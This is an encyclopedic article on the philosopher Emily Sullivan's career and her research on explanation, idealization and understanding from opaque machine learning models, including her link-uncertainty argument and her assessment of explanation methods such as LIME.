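# Emily Sullivan: career and research in the philosophy of machine learning

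## Sullivan's training, academic posts and grants

Emily Sullivan is an American philosopher of science who studies machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which engineers fit a program to large amounts of data instead of writing its rules by hand. Biologists use such programs to predict protein structures, and tax authorities have used them to look for fraud. Often nobody can follow in detail how the program reaches a result. Sullivan asks whether people can still use such programs to explain and understand things, and what a good explanation requires when the result affects someone's life.

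Sullivan has been Senior Lecturer in the Philosophy of Technology at the University of Edinburgh and Co-Director of its Centre for Technomoral Futures since August 2025. She joined the Centre's director, the philosopher Shannon Vallor. The Centre's notice of her appointment, *Philosophy of Machine Learning Expert, Dr Emily Sullivan, to join the Centre*, gives the titles and the month. The Edinburgh Futures Institute's staff profile, *Emily Sullivan*, still listed her in both posts in August 2026. Some older university web pages list Utrecht or Eindhoven as her employer.

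### Explanation and understanding in the early work

Sullivan studied philosophy, politics and economics at Sarah Lawrence College and received her PhD in philosophy from Fordham University in New York in 2016. Fordham catalogues her dissertation under the name Emily Mumm. The International Association for Computing and Philosophy (IACAP) published the fullest short account of her career, *2025 Simon Award Winner*, when it gave her the prize.

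The dissertation is about understanding, which here means grasping why something happens rather than only knowing or predicting that it does. A sailor with a tide table can predict high water to the minute without understanding the tides, while someone who can trace them to the pull of the moon and sun understands them at least in part. In *Expert Knowing*, Mumm (2016) defended the definition of understanding as grasping a correct explanation. Both "correct explanation" and "grasp" need to be explained before this definition is very informative.

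Mumm held that scientific explanations, which are accounts of why something happens, are always causal. Many philosophers disagree. One common counterexample is a parent who cannot share twenty-three strawberries equally among three children. The reason seems to be that three does not divide twenty-three, and no cause appears to be involved. Mumm argued that if we first isolate exactly what we want explained, and then look at what the abstraction contributes, such examples turn out to be causal explanations.

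"Correct" is harder, because scientists say false things on purpose. A physicist explaining how a gas behaves will often assume that its particles never interact, which is untrue of any real gas. Philosophers call such an assumption an idealization. In the abstract of a talk at the University of Groningen, Sullivan described idealizations as "deliberate distortions" that scientists introduce into theories and models. If every part of an explanation had to be true for it to give understanding, the physicist's explanation would give none, and neither would much of our best science.

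Mumm answered that an idealization can show which factors make a difference to the causal story and which do not. In the gas example, the molecules do attract and repel one another, but in a thin gas these forces have little to do with why the pressure rises as the volume shrinks. By setting the forces to zero, the physicist marks them as irrelevant to that question, and they are, or very nearly. The physicist therefore learns something true from a false assumption. This defence works only where the neglected factor makes little difference. Near the point at which the gas condenses into a liquid, the forces matter a great deal. Sullivan returned to the problem with the philosopher Kareem Khalifa in 2019, and it is central to the project she now leads.

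A toy model is a very simple, highly idealized model that scientists use to explore a phenomenon. For example, a biologist can reduce an ecosystem to two equations, one for the number of foxes and one for the number of rabbits, and use them to explore why the two populations rise and fall in turn. The equations leave out weather, disease and every other species. Sullivan explained in *Breathing and 'toys'*, a Utrecht University article about her current project, that every scientific domain has its own toy models, which researchers "play around" with to gain insight into something more complex.

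The remaining term is "grasp". Philosophers usually treat belief as neutral about truth, since a person can believe something false, while knowledge requires truth. Mumm proposed a similarly neutral state for understanding, called an "apparent-grasp". An eighteenth-century chemist who explained fire by the release of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist, would have had one, because the chemist could follow the explanation even though it was wrong. On this account, an apparent-grasp is an attitude towards a proposition, as belief is, and it becomes understanding only when the explanation is correct.

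Understanding is therefore a different attitude from knowledge, although how much a person understands still depends on how much that person knows. Mumm argued that understanding is more valuable than knowledge because it has a social function as a mark of expertise, rejecting the common answer that it is a superior kind of intellectual achievement. It seems to follow that this extra value depends on having other people around. A hermit who understood the tides would have a lot of connected knowledge, but there would be nobody to whom that understanding could mark expertise. Some readers will find this account too deflationary, but it brought the relation between experts and the people who rely on them into Sullivan's work before Sullivan turned to machine learning.

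Sullivan returned to one part of this account in "Understanding: Not Know-How" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2018). Philosophers who study knowledge largely agree that a person who understands why something happened has abilities such as constructing an explanation, drawing conclusions and answering questions. Many had concluded from this that understanding is a form of know-how, closer to being able to ride a bicycle than to knowing a fact.

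One of her cases adapts an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. A daughter knows that sparking batteries caused a house fire, but she cannot explain how. Most people will want to say that she knows why the house burned but does not yet understand why. Some philosophers reply that she does understand, but very little. Either way, the usual diagnosis is that she lacks the know-how to give an explanation.

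Sullivan thinks this diagnosis confuses different senses of "ability". Some abilities are practical, like driving, while others are cognitive and let a person judge correctly across a range of similar cases. Ordinary knowledge of facts already involves these cognitive abilities. Someone who can see that a particular battery caused a fire in one house can also make judgments about a fire in another house, or about a different type of battery, yet nobody concludes that knowing what caused a fire is a practical skill. If explaining and answering questions use the same cognitive abilities, the fact that understanding involves them is no reason to call it a skill either. Sullivan thinks there is something right in the objection that a person without language can understand something but answer no questions about it. For simplicity, she considers only people with the usual abilities, including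 linguistic ones.

The argument removes one popular reason for thinking that understanding cannot reduce to knowledge. It does not prove that understanding is nothing more than knowledge, and the dissertation had treated the two as different attitudes.

### Delft, Eindhoven, Utrecht and Edinburgh

After Fordham, Sullivan moved to the Netherlands for two postdoctoral posts at Delft University of Technology, one in the Philosophy and Ethics of Technology group and the other in Web Information Systems, a computer science group. In a profile for Eindhoven University of Technology, she recalled working on explanation, recommendation systems and decision support systems. She gave as an example a model that Dutch ship inspectors use to work out which ship is most likely to violate certain regulations.

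The last basic concept is opacity, the extent to which people cannot follow how a model gets from its inputs to its outputs. Suppose an inspector sees a ship at the top of the ship model's list but cannot follow how the model put it there. The model is then opaque to that inspector, however often its warnings are right. Opacity can vary from person to person, since an engineer may be able to follow steps that the inspector cannot.

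Opaque models pose a problem for the dissertation's definition of understanding as grasping a correct explanation. A person who has an accurate prediction but no idea where it came from would seem to have nothing to grasp. Simple idealized models seem to offer much more to grasp, even though they are false. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan 2019), which lists the Web Information Systems group as her affiliation, starts from this contrast.

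Sullivan then became an assistant professor in the Philosophy and Ethics group at Eindhoven, most likely in January 2020. In the undated profile, she wrote that she had worked there "since January this year". The 2019 paper still lists Delft as her affiliation, and the university described her as an assistant professor in November 2020. She came on an Irène Curie Fellowship, a programme to recruit women to the university's mostly male academic staff. The fellowship let her hire a postdoc from the start and offered mentoring and coaching, and she said these benefits helped her choose Eindhoven over other opportunities. She supported the programme but reported some resistance to it among the people she met there.

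At Eindhoven, Sullivan co-founded and co-directed the Eindhoven Center for the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence. Its members come mostly from the Philosophy and Ethics group. They take part in interdisciplinary AI research and work with companies, policymakers and civil society groups, according to the centre's page from 4TU.Ethics, the ethics network of the Dutch technical universities.

Sullivan had moved to Utrecht University by 18 January 2024, when she lectured in Leiden on whether machine learning in science is "just a toy". Leiden University's *LTP Lecture Machine Learning in Science* (2024) describes her as a Utrecht philosopher. An announcement from Umeå University in Sweden for a talk on the same theme lists her as an assistant professor at Utrecht. By the time of her 2025 prize, she was an associate professor in Utrecht's Theoretical Philosophy group. She also leads the Normative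 Philosophy of Science Lab, which was part of her work at Utrecht by November 2024. She moved to Edinburgh in August 2025.

### Grants, prize and editorships

Two large personal grants have paid for much of Sullivan's work on machine learning. The first was a Veni, which the Dutch Research Council gives to researchers who have recently finished a PhD. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Five TU/e researchers receive Veni grants* announced it on 5 November 2020. The grant was worth up to €250,000 over three years. The council funded 162 of the 1,127 applicants that year, or about 14 percent. Sullivan's project, "Explain Yourself! The scope of understanding and explanation from machine learning models", was designed to investigate whether people can gain any understanding from such models, and what the answer means for existing theories of explanation.

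Sources give slightly different dates for the project. The host university's project record, Eindhoven University of Technology's *Explain Yourself!*, dates it from 1 February 2021 to 31 January 2024. 4TU.Ethics' *Explain Yourself!* puts the start in January 2021, and the Umeå announcement had the grant running through April 2024. The University of Edinburgh's staff profile, *Emily Sullivan*, dates the grant 2020–2024, probably because it counts from the year of the award. The Eindhoven record gives the most exact dates. If it is right, Sullivan changed universities shortly before the project ended, or earlier.

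The second, much larger grant is a €1.5 million Starting Grant from the European Research Council (ERC), which runs from 2025 to 2030. The project, "Machine Learning in Science and Society: A Dangerous Toy?", treats machine learning models as a kind of toy model. In its appointment notice, Edinburgh called Sullivan "one of only ten researchers" to receive the honour, but that figure almost certainly refers to Utrecht alone. According to Utrecht University's *ERC Starting Grant for ten Utrecht-based researchers*, the council made 494 such awards that year, worth close to €780 million in total. Eight went to the university and two to its medical centre.

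Sullivan won the grant while at Utrecht and began recruiting there. Sullivan (2024), in *PhD Position in Philosophy of Science and Ethics of AI*, advertised a four-year doctoral post on a team with her and two postdocs. She also gave a reason for bringing philosophy of science into the ethics of AI. Most discussion of machine learning in society, she wrote, has concerned fairness, bias, justice and the right to an explanation. She considered those issues still important, but raised the prior worry that the models may not be giving people genuine information or knowledge. Edinburgh lists the project as her current grant.

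In 2025 IACAP gave Sullivan its Herbert A. Simon Award for Outstanding Research in Computing and Philosophy. The award goes to early-career scholars whose research the association thinks is likely to reshape debates at the intersection of the two fields. The board cited her contributions to the epistemology of machine learning and to the understanding of trust, reliability and explanation. The award included a keynote address at the association's conference at the University of Twente that July.

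Sullivan is an associate editor of the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*. She held the same position at the *European Journal for Philosophy of Science* during her Eindhoven years, according to Eindhoven University of Technology's *Emily Sullivan*. She also publishes at computing conferences, including the main one on fairness, accountability and transparency. Much of her work is collaborative. Seven of the twelve key publications in the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *The way that AI technology mediates knowledge, understanding, and our practice* have co-authors. These include the paper with Khalifa and two studies of online networks by a seven-person team with the philosopher Mark Alfano.

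## How an opaque model can give understanding

Philosophers of science have often held that simple models give the most understanding. Users can change an assumption in a simple model and see what happens, which helps them identify the factors that matter. It also seems natural to think that people must understand how a model works before they can use it to understand anything else. Yet scientists were adopting deep neural networks, which nobody could follow in detail. Either the scientists were giving up understanding for something else, such as accurate predictions, or the philosophers were wrong about where understanding comes from.

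In "Understanding from Machine Learning Models", which appeared online in 2019 and in print in 2022, Sullivan argues, against other philosophers, that the main obstacle to understanding is usually link uncertainty and that opacity matters much less. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting a model to its target phenomenon, the part of the world that people use the model to explain or predict.

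### Schelling's checkerboard

The argument starts with a model from outside machine learning. The economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know why so many neighbourhoods are racially segregated. He put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard, left some squares empty, and gave every coin the same mild preference, that at least 30% of its neighbours should be of its own kind. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if this preference isn't met. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays put when five of them are of the other kind, and moves when six are. Even with a preference this weak, the board is segregated by the time no coin needs to move.

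The rule just given explains how the simulation works. Schelling wanted to know whether segregation in the world could come about through individual preferences alone, without institutional racism. If we read the coins as people of different races and the empty squares as vacant houses, the model shows that it could. This is a how-possibly explanation, which shows how something could come about without giving evidence that it actually came about that way.

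Someone who asks why Chicago is segregated needs more than this, because landlords and mortgage lenders might be what divides the city, even if mild preferences are enough to divide a checkerboard. When Schelling introduced the model, nobody had shown that such preferences drive where people move, so link uncertainty was high. In the early 1990s the geographer W. A. V. Clark tested the model against survey evidence about where people wanted to live, and found limited support for it. Sullivan points out that if the evidence had instead shown that all segregation came from institutional racism, the model would explain none of it, even though the rule for moving the coins would be the same.

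The new evidence did not make the model redundant either. A survey can show what people prefer, but we need a model like Schelling's to see how weak preferences add up to a divided city.

None of this depends on how anyone builds the model. Schelling used coins, and later researchers wrote many computer versions. The choice of programming language changes what happens inside the computer, but we learn nothing about segregation from it. Sullivan also gives the example of a program that computes the factorial of 7 (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). The program can keep a running product or repeatedly reduce the problem to a smaller factorial. Both methods give 5,040, so a climate scientist whose model needs that number doesn't need to know which one the program used.

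She calls such hidden details "implementation black boxes", and some of them are quite large. If the program picks at random which coin moves next, nobody can predict where a particular coin will end up, but the explanation of segregation doesn't depend on any one coin's path.

There is a limit to how opaque a model can be and still give understanding. Suppose we knew only that Schelling's model takes in scattered dots and produces clustered ones. We would not know that the model had anything to do with preferences, so we could hardly use it to explain segregation in terms of preferences. Even here background knowledge helps, since the opacity of a sealed box that computes factorials doesn't matter to someone who already knows what a factorial is.

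### What engineers know about a neural network

Is a deep neural network a sealed box in this sense? It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a fixed mathematical function to the total, and passes on the result. Engineers choose the function and the number of layers, but not the weights, of which a large network may have hundreds of millions. The weights usually start out random. In standard training, a procedure repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The engineers then test the network on examples they kept out of the training.

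Sullivan concludes that modelers know a fair amount about an opaque model. They know what its task is, how its training works, and why statistical theory gives them some reason to expect success on new cases. They also have indirect checks such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output. Such a check can reveal that a program for telling wolves from dogs relies on snow in the background.

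People who build neural networks cannot interpret most of the individual weights. Joel Dudley, who helped to build a medical network called Deep Patient, said that "we can build these models, but we don't know how they work". Sullivan takes both halves of that remark equally seriously. Someone who knows how to build and improve a network knows more than its inputs and outputs.

### Three equally opaque networks

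To separate opacity from link uncertainty, Sullivan compares three networks that other researchers published between 2016 and 2018. The networks are old for the field, but her argument only requires that they were about equally opaque.

Researchers at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York trained the Deep Patient network on the medical records of over 700,000 patients. They studied its predictions for 76,214 of those patients, who each had at least ten earlier records and a new diagnosis in 2014. The network covered 78 conditions, including severe diabetes and schizophrenia, and raised predictive accuracy by 15%. Sullivan thinks the model gives a how-possibly explanation, because it shows how a single model can predict many different diseases from past records.

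Deep Patient does not explain why a particular patient became ill. The network did surprisingly badly at predicting diabetes without complications. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, which makes having had the test a poor predictor of who will develop the disease. This suggests that the network was partly tracking doctors' decisions to order tests. Sullivan thinks that clinical trials, long-term studies and further statistical models could reduce the link uncertainty, and that Deep Patient could then help people understand how diseases develop.

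The next network classified photographs of moles as melanoma or healthy, and its developers reported that it did better than dermatologists. Link uncertainty is much lower here because doctors already have extensive evidence connecting a mole's appearance to cancer, and they use appearance to decide which moles to biopsy. A doctor can therefore use the network to explain to a patient why a mole needs a biopsy. The developers had trained it mainly on white skin, which made it unreliable on other skin tones. Sullivan regards this as a serious ethical issue, but says it limits the understanding to part of the population rather than removing it.

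The opposite extreme is a network that its developers said could infer sexual orientation from faces. They used photographs of white Americans from dating websites. Given five photographs of a gay person and five of a straight person, the network could tell which was which 91% of the time for men and 83% for women, compared with 50% for guessing. The developers took this as support for a theory that hormone exposure before birth influences both sexual orientation and facial features.

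Sullivan rejects that inference. The developers noted that the network was using cues such as grooming and the conventions of dating-profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones in the womb. They had also treated orientation as binary and fixed, and openly gay users of dating sites as representative of all gay people. Much of the other evidence counted against the theory or against a connection between orientation and facial features. Link uncertainty was therefore very high, and the network gave no understanding of where sexual orientation comes from. Sullivan adds that the network could have given that understanding despite its opacity if the surrounding evidence had supported the connection.

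The comparison is good evidence that link uncertainty matters, but it cannot show that opacity does not matter, because it holds opacity fixed. To test opacity in the same way, we would need to compare a transparent model and an opaque one, with equally good evidence behind them, and see whether people understood more with the transparent one.

The three cases also involve different questions. The melanoma network is credited with helping to explain why a doctor should biopsy a mole, though it doesn't show why moles become cancerous. Deep Patient is judged on the harder question of why people get ill. Some of the difference in understanding may come from these different questions rather than from the evidence behind each model.

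So the claim about opacity has to rest on the Schelling and factorial examples, and on the claim that engineers know enough about how their networks work.

### Does opacity matter after all?

Some philosophers reply that neural networks are not much like factorial programs. One line can state the right output of a factorial program for any input, but nobody can do this for a program that reads handwritten digits. Even with only 28 by 28 pixels, all black or white, there are 2<sup>784</sup> possible images, or about 10<sup>236</sup>, and people have labelled a tiny fraction of them. Schelling also chose his own rule and could reason about it, whereas a network's rule comes out of training. Saliency maps do not help much, because each one concerns a single image. Computer scientists have also found that some popular methods of making these maps fail basic tests, such as whether the map changes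 when the network's weights are scrambled.

These critics' main objection is about what counts as understanding. Sullivan tries not to commit to a theory of it. If suggesting hypotheses and showing what is possible are enough, the critics agree that opaque networks can provide understanding, but they find the claim rather weak. If understanding why something happens requires a nearly correct explanation, they think the claim is false. A network can predict well by relying on a misleading correlation, and unless we know which features it uses, we cannot tell whether they explain anything.

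They also dispute that Deep Patient gives a how-possibly explanation of disease, because showing that schizophrenia can be predicted from medical records does not identify even a possible cause of it. This objection seems right, and it weakens one of Sullivan's main examples.

The worry about misleading correlations is less decisive. Sullivan can reply that it concerns link uncertainty, since the question is whether the features the network uses are connected in the right way to the disease. The critics anticipate this reply and say that finding out which features a network uses is a way of learning about the network, so we cannot neatly separate understanding a model from establishing its link to the world.

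Sullivan addresses this issue most directly in a short reply to two other philosophers. In *Understanding from Deep Learning Models in Context*, Shech and Tamir (2023) distinguish details of mere implementation, like the colour of the ink on a map, from details more like the map's topology, meaning which places connect to which. (The online copy is dated 2023, but the book containing the chapter and Sullivan's reply came out in 2022.) They think topological details can be irrelevant too, but only in some contexts.

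In *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, Sullivan doubts that there are two kinds of detail here. A program that draws the New York subway has to get the connections between stations right, but how it computes them does not matter. What counts as a mere detail also depends on the question. The programming language is irrelevant to someone studying segregation but may be very relevant to someone asking why a program fails in use.

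She then allows that the features a model relies on become "more salient" when researchers work out how to reduce link uncertainty. This partly answers the earlier objection, because it means that people sometimes need to look inside a network to establish its connection with the world. She still thinks the problem is largely external, and that researchers solve it by comparing a model with other models and with evidence from elsewhere.

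Shech and Tamir also point out that "link uncertainty" covers two failures. A model may lack empirical support, or its data may not properly represent what people want to study. Sullivan mostly welcomes this distinction and adds the example of a pneumonia model that found a real pattern in hospital data but was a poor guide to treatment. The larger disagreement is about what a network helps people understand. Shech and Tamir suggest that it helps them understand relationships between features in the data, and that we should not expect causal explanations as well. Sullivan answers that models are "merely a means" to understanding something else. A doctor studying Deep Patient wants to understand disease, and patterns in the records are useful only for that purpose.

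### How a model leads people to an explanation

This answer draws on an idea that Sullivan had developed with the philosopher Insa Lawler in *Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation*. Philosophers often speak as if a model itself explains something. Lawler and Sullivan use the term "model explanation" only when the core of the model's content is the same as the core of the explanation. They call an explanation "model-induced" when building or using a model was a decisive part of how people arrived at it.

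Lawler and Sullivan give the example of honeybees, which often leave a food source before filling the stomach in which they carry nectar. Biologists explained this with a model that assumes, among other things, an arbitrarily large population of bees and no overlap between generations. Both assumptions are false, but neither is part of the explanation, which is that bees maximize their energy efficiency rather than their rate of energy intake. The model was still essential, because it reproduced the bees' behaviour and the alternative models did not. Lawler and Sullivan draw the same conclusion about standard examples involving fluids and rainbows.

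On this view, a neural network can lead researchers to an explanation of disease without containing one, though they then have to support that explanation with other evidence. The comparison with the bees is imperfect because the biologists had put the assumption about efficiency into their model, so they knew which idea to credit when the model matched the bees. Nobody put a hypothesis about schizophrenia into Deep Patient. If the network has picked up something that would suggest a good one, researchers have to extract it, and opacity makes that harder. Opacity may matter a good deal while researchers are looking for a hypothesis and much less once they have one to test. This fits with Shech and Tamir's argument that directly studying a network's hidden layers, the ones between input and output, can improve understanding of the phenomenon.

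In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) argues that Sullivan generally overstates the role of machine learning models in explanation. Jensen mainly objects to comparing them to toy models such as Schelling's, a comparison Sullivan develops further in *Do ML models represent their targets?* Jensen would instead compare them to phenomenological models, which capture a pattern in observations without giving the mechanism behind it. A tide table based only on harbour records is a simple example. It has plenty of empirical support but leaves out the mechanism, a kind of gap Jensen calls "mechanism uncertainty".

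*Machine learning and theory-ladenness* (2026) starts from a similar comparison and concludes that people can build machine learning models with little regard for the theories of the relevant science. If so, these models differ in an important way from Schelling's, which described a mechanism without data to show that it operated in real cities. The builders of Deep Patient had a great deal of data but no mechanism.

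This dispute is partly about words. Sullivan asks for evidence connecting the causes or dependencies that a model uncovers to those in the world, and evidence about mechanisms would presumably count. But Jensen's term probably better describes what the Mount Sinai researchers still had to find out, because unlike Schelling, they had no candidate mechanism to test.

### Black holes and language models

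Scientists are considering opaque methods for the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes that produces images of black holes. Its data are so sparse that many very different images would fit them, and the analysis is slow. An image the collaboration published in 2025 used data from 2021. Machine learning could speed up the analysis.

Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, see their work as continuous with Sullivan's. They argue that astronomers can establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining its inner workings, but should trust it only where other methods provide independent checks. In those settings they see little need to push for methods that people can interpret. They are more worried about the simulations of hot plasma that astronomers use to study Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. They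 argue that modellers do not fully understand why these simulations succeed or fail, and that machine learning methods that depend on the simulations inherit this problem.

This supports Sullivan's emphasis on outside evidence, but a reliable result is not enough for understanding. An astronomer could have good reason to trust an image of a black hole without knowing why the black hole looks that way.

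Independent checks on an explanation can be harder to find. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, discusses using machine learning, particularly large language models, to propose mechanisms from observational data. Where these methods do best, many incompatible mechanisms would produce practically the same data. McCormick concludes that neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation is enough to show that anyone has found the right mechanism. In Sullivan's terms, researchers at that point have at best a how-possibly explanation.

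McCormick considers the problem especially dangerous with language models. One likely reason is that Deep Patient produced only predictions, which doctors had to explain themselves, so it was obvious that the explanation was missing. A language model can write a plausible mechanism in seconds, and a researcher may not notice that nobody has yet collected the evidence for it.

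## When false assumptions in a model are harmless

In the dissertation, Sullivan defended idealizations because they can show which factors make no difference, as when a physicist sets the forces between gas molecules to zero. In *Idealizations and Understanding*, Sullivan and Khalifa (2019) argue that we have no good reason to think the falsehood itself helps the physicist understand the gas. On their account, false assumptions make calculations easier and make important features stand out, but any understanding comes from the parts of the model that are approximately true.

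They call the opposing view "epistemic instrumentalism". It holds that some falsehoods have epistemic value, meaning value for knowledge and understanding, because they are a means to understanding. In earlier work with other co-authors, Khalifa held a version of this view that assumed easier calculation and greater salience were epistemic benefits. Khalifa withdraws that assumption in a footnote to the 2019 paper.

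### The gas law with and without its false assumption

The ideal gas law is

PV = NkT

where P is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, N the number of particles, T the temperature and k a fixed number called Boltzmann's constant. At a constant temperature, halving the volume doubles the pressure.

Physicists can derive the ideal gas law from a quantity Z, a weighted sum over all the states the gas could be in. If the particles never interact, each can be anywhere in the container regardless of where the others are, and Z is V<sup>N</sup> multiplied by a factor that depends only on temperature. The pressure is kT times the rate at which the logarithm of Z grows with volume. That rate is N/V, so P = NkT/V.

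Sullivan and Khalifa examine the false assumption in three steps. The first is "downplaying" it, which means showing that it makes a calculation easier or a feature more noticeable, and setting the forces to zero does both.

The next step, "de-idealizing", is to replace the false assumption with something more accurate and check whether the same insight is still available. Physicists who keep the forces in their calculation get the virial equation:

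PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + D/V³ + ...

B accounts for interactions between pairs of molecules, C for interactions among three, and so on. If all these corrections were zero, the right-hand side would be 1 and the equation would reduce to the ideal gas law. Suppose that for a fixed amount of gas at a fixed temperature, B is 0.1 litres and C is 0.01 square litres. I made these numbers up to keep the arithmetic simple.

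| Volume | B/V | C/V² | PV/NkT with both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| 10 litres | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.0101 |
| 100 litres | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1.001001 |

In the one-litre container, the pressure is 11% higher than the ideal gas law predicts. In the 100-litre container, the difference is about 0.1%. Someone who works this out learns that interactions hardly matter in a thin gas, without assuming there are none.

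The last step, "demythologizing", is to show that the idealization succeeds only where it agrees with the more accurate account. If B/V had stayed large as the volume grew, physicists who set the forces to zero would have ignored something important.

### Replies to Strevens, Elgin and Bokulich

The philosopher Michael Strevens holds that idealizations help people understand by flagging irrelevant factors, much as Sullivan had argued in the dissertation. Catherine Elgin goes further and argues that some falsehoods are central to understanding, because a false model can exemplify true features of the thing it describes. Sullivan and Khalifa reply to both that flagging or exemplifying a feature makes it salient, but that salience is not in itself valuable for understanding, since propaganda can make a falsehood salient.

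A defender of Strevens could say that without the idealization, scientists would have been less likely to discover that the forces are irrelevant. Sullivan and Khalifa reply by imagining people who can see that Einstein's IQ is irrelevant to gases only by pretending that gas particles are a community of sentient beings that has banished Einstein. The pretence helps them, but we would hardly call it epistemically valuable. Sullivan and Khalifa would rather credit claims that are approximately true and have valuable consequences. This standard excludes the Einstein pretence, but it also excludes every idealization under dispute, so I doubt it would persuade Strevens.

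Alisa Bokulich discusses a harder case. When a ball bounces around a table shaped like a stadium, most of its possible paths are chaotic, but a few repeat in simple shapes such as a bow tie. A quantum particle on the same table cannot follow any of these paths, because it never has a definite position and a definite momentum at the same time. Yet in many of its states, the particle is most likely to be found near a few of the repeating paths. Physicists explain this pattern using those paths, even though the particle cannot follow them. Bokulich thinks this explanation gives more understanding than a purely quantum one, because it answers more questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

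Sullivan and Khalifa object that Bokulich never identifies a question that only the fictional paths can answer. Physicists can solve the quantum equations numerically, change the inputs and see what happens. They have also derived the pattern from quantum mechanics alone, which shows why the shortcut works.

The shortcut seems to give more understanding, and Sullivan and Khalifa suspect this is because people confuse understanding the phenomenon with legibility, which is how easily they can understand the model. A crackpot theory can be perfectly legible without explaining anything, and most people may find a correct explanation too difficult to follow.

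Sullivan and Khalifa allow that a model may give understanding only to scientists who find it legible, and that sometimes only the idealized version is legible. This concedes a lot, because if nobody could have understood the phenomenon without the false assumption, "convenience" seems too weak a word for its contribution. We would not normally call glasses merely convenient for someone who cannot read without them. They could answer that the assumption, like the glasses, makes something legible without adding to its content.

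Their argument is also less secure outside physics. The economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed that in a perfect market, with no taxes and fully rational investors, a company's value would not depend on how much of its funding was debt. Real markets differ from this false model, and economists use it as a baseline for finding out why. Sullivan and Khalifa respond that economists can find the same differences by statistical analysis of company data, without idealizing. But such analyses often make assumptions that may also be false, such as that one quantity rises in a straight line with another.

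How-possibly explanations are easier to reconcile with the view that understanding comes from true claims. It can be true that mild preferences alone could segregate a city even if they have never done so, and the understanding comes from that true claim about what is possible.

By 2026, as Potochnik describes in *Abandoning Veritism*, both sides accepted that idealizations help scientists explain things and that explanations must be accurate in some way. Potochnik thinks idealizations help *because* they are false. Biologists and political scientists use game theory to explain cooperation among bacteria and among governments. They falsely assume that strategies spread exactly in proportion to their success. If a biologist replaced this assumption with the real genetics of one species, the explanation would be more accurate, but it would no longer show the pattern that bacteria and governments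 share.

Potochnik also points out that scientists keep using the ideal gas law when better equations are available. Sullivan and Khalifa can explain this, since they allow scientists to use a convenient idealization forever. The point about general patterns is stronger, because a more accurate account of one case may not reveal what it has in common with others. Potochnik claims only that emphasizing the value of falsehoods explains more about how science works, and does not claim to have refuted views like Sullivan and Khalifa's.

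### Separating idealization from deception

The dispute matters in practice for explainable AI, the field that develops simplified accounts of why a machine learning model gave an output. In 2019, computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that such explanations of black-box models, whose workings people cannot follow, "must be wrong", and that people should stop using these models for high-stakes decisions. In *SIDEs* (2024), Sullivan replies that falsehood alone cannot be the problem, because the ideal gas law is useful even though it is false.

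Some false assumptions do cause harm. In 2021, the Dutch health institute RIVM used a model in which nitrogen pollution from roads travelled only 5 kilometres, while pollution from farms travelled much further. This simplified the computation but put too much of the blame on farms, and the assumption was later dropped. Sullivan wants a way to tell whether an explanation of a black-box model is more like the gas law or the nitrogen model.

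Suppose a bank's model refuses someone a loan, and an explanation method called LIME gives high debt as the main reason. LIME makes small changes to the applicant's data, measures how the model's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The sum misrepresents the bank's model as a whole, but it may be good enough for data close to this applicant's.

Sullivan's test starts with the purpose of the explanation. The applicant may want to understand the decision or to learn what to change to get a different one (algorithmic recourse). Suppose the applicant wants to understand the decision.

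The researchers then have to say what kind of idealization they are using and why it suits that purpose. Sullivan's working hypothesis is Strevens's view that a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the result. The philosopher Will Fleisher had already argued that methods like LIME are meant to idealize in this way, and Sullivan asks whether they succeed.

To find out, researchers need a rule they can test. Call the bank's model *b* and the explanation's simplified model *e*. Sullivan considers three rules:

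- **Map:** *e* must give the same output as *b* for every input.
- **Elimination:** *b* must reach the same decision after researchers remove any of the features that *e* treats as irrelevant.
- **Prob:** one of the other rules must hold with a probability above some threshold.

Map is hard to satisfy, but satisfying it is not enough for understanding. The bank's model might rely on postcodes while the simplified model relies on debt, and the two could still give the same decision for every applicant. Elimination comes closer to what the applicant wants to know. If LIME treats age as irrelevant, removing age should not turn the refusal into an approval. Researchers would have to decide what "removing" a feature means, since most trained models need a value for every input.

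The last stage is to check whether the explanation misleads the applicant about its purpose or limits. A physicist knows where the ideal gas law stops working, but a loan applicant probably doesn't know that LIME's explanation is a simplification. If the explanation misleads the applicant, it therefore fails, even if it has passed the earlier stages.

LIME does not do well on this test. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues found that even the best method they tried agreed with the black-box model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often scored lower. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tested elimination directly. But Dylan Slack and colleagues had hidden the feature that mattered most to a decision from LIME and SHAP, another leading method, which suggests that neither reliably satisfies the rule.

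The standard changes if the applicant wants recourse. Advice may leave out the main reason for a refusal, such as the applicant's gender, as long as nobody presents the advice as an explanation of the decision. But it has to work in the world as well as in the model. Telling someone to earn more while keeping everything else the same is poor advice if they would have to change jobs to earn more and the bank penalizes recent job changes. Sullivan cites a survey by Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues, who found that most work on recourse does not try to capture such causal connections.

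*SIDEs* therefore concedes a lot to Rudin. Sullivan shows that a false explanation could be legitimate, but finds that the leading methods probably distort things that matter. One remedy she considers is to use several methods together, as chemists use incompatible models of the same molecule. For example, an attack designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. But someone would have to decide what to do when the methods disagree, and seeing several explanations can confuse people. Sullivan thinks this approach may be useful only to engineers auditing a model.

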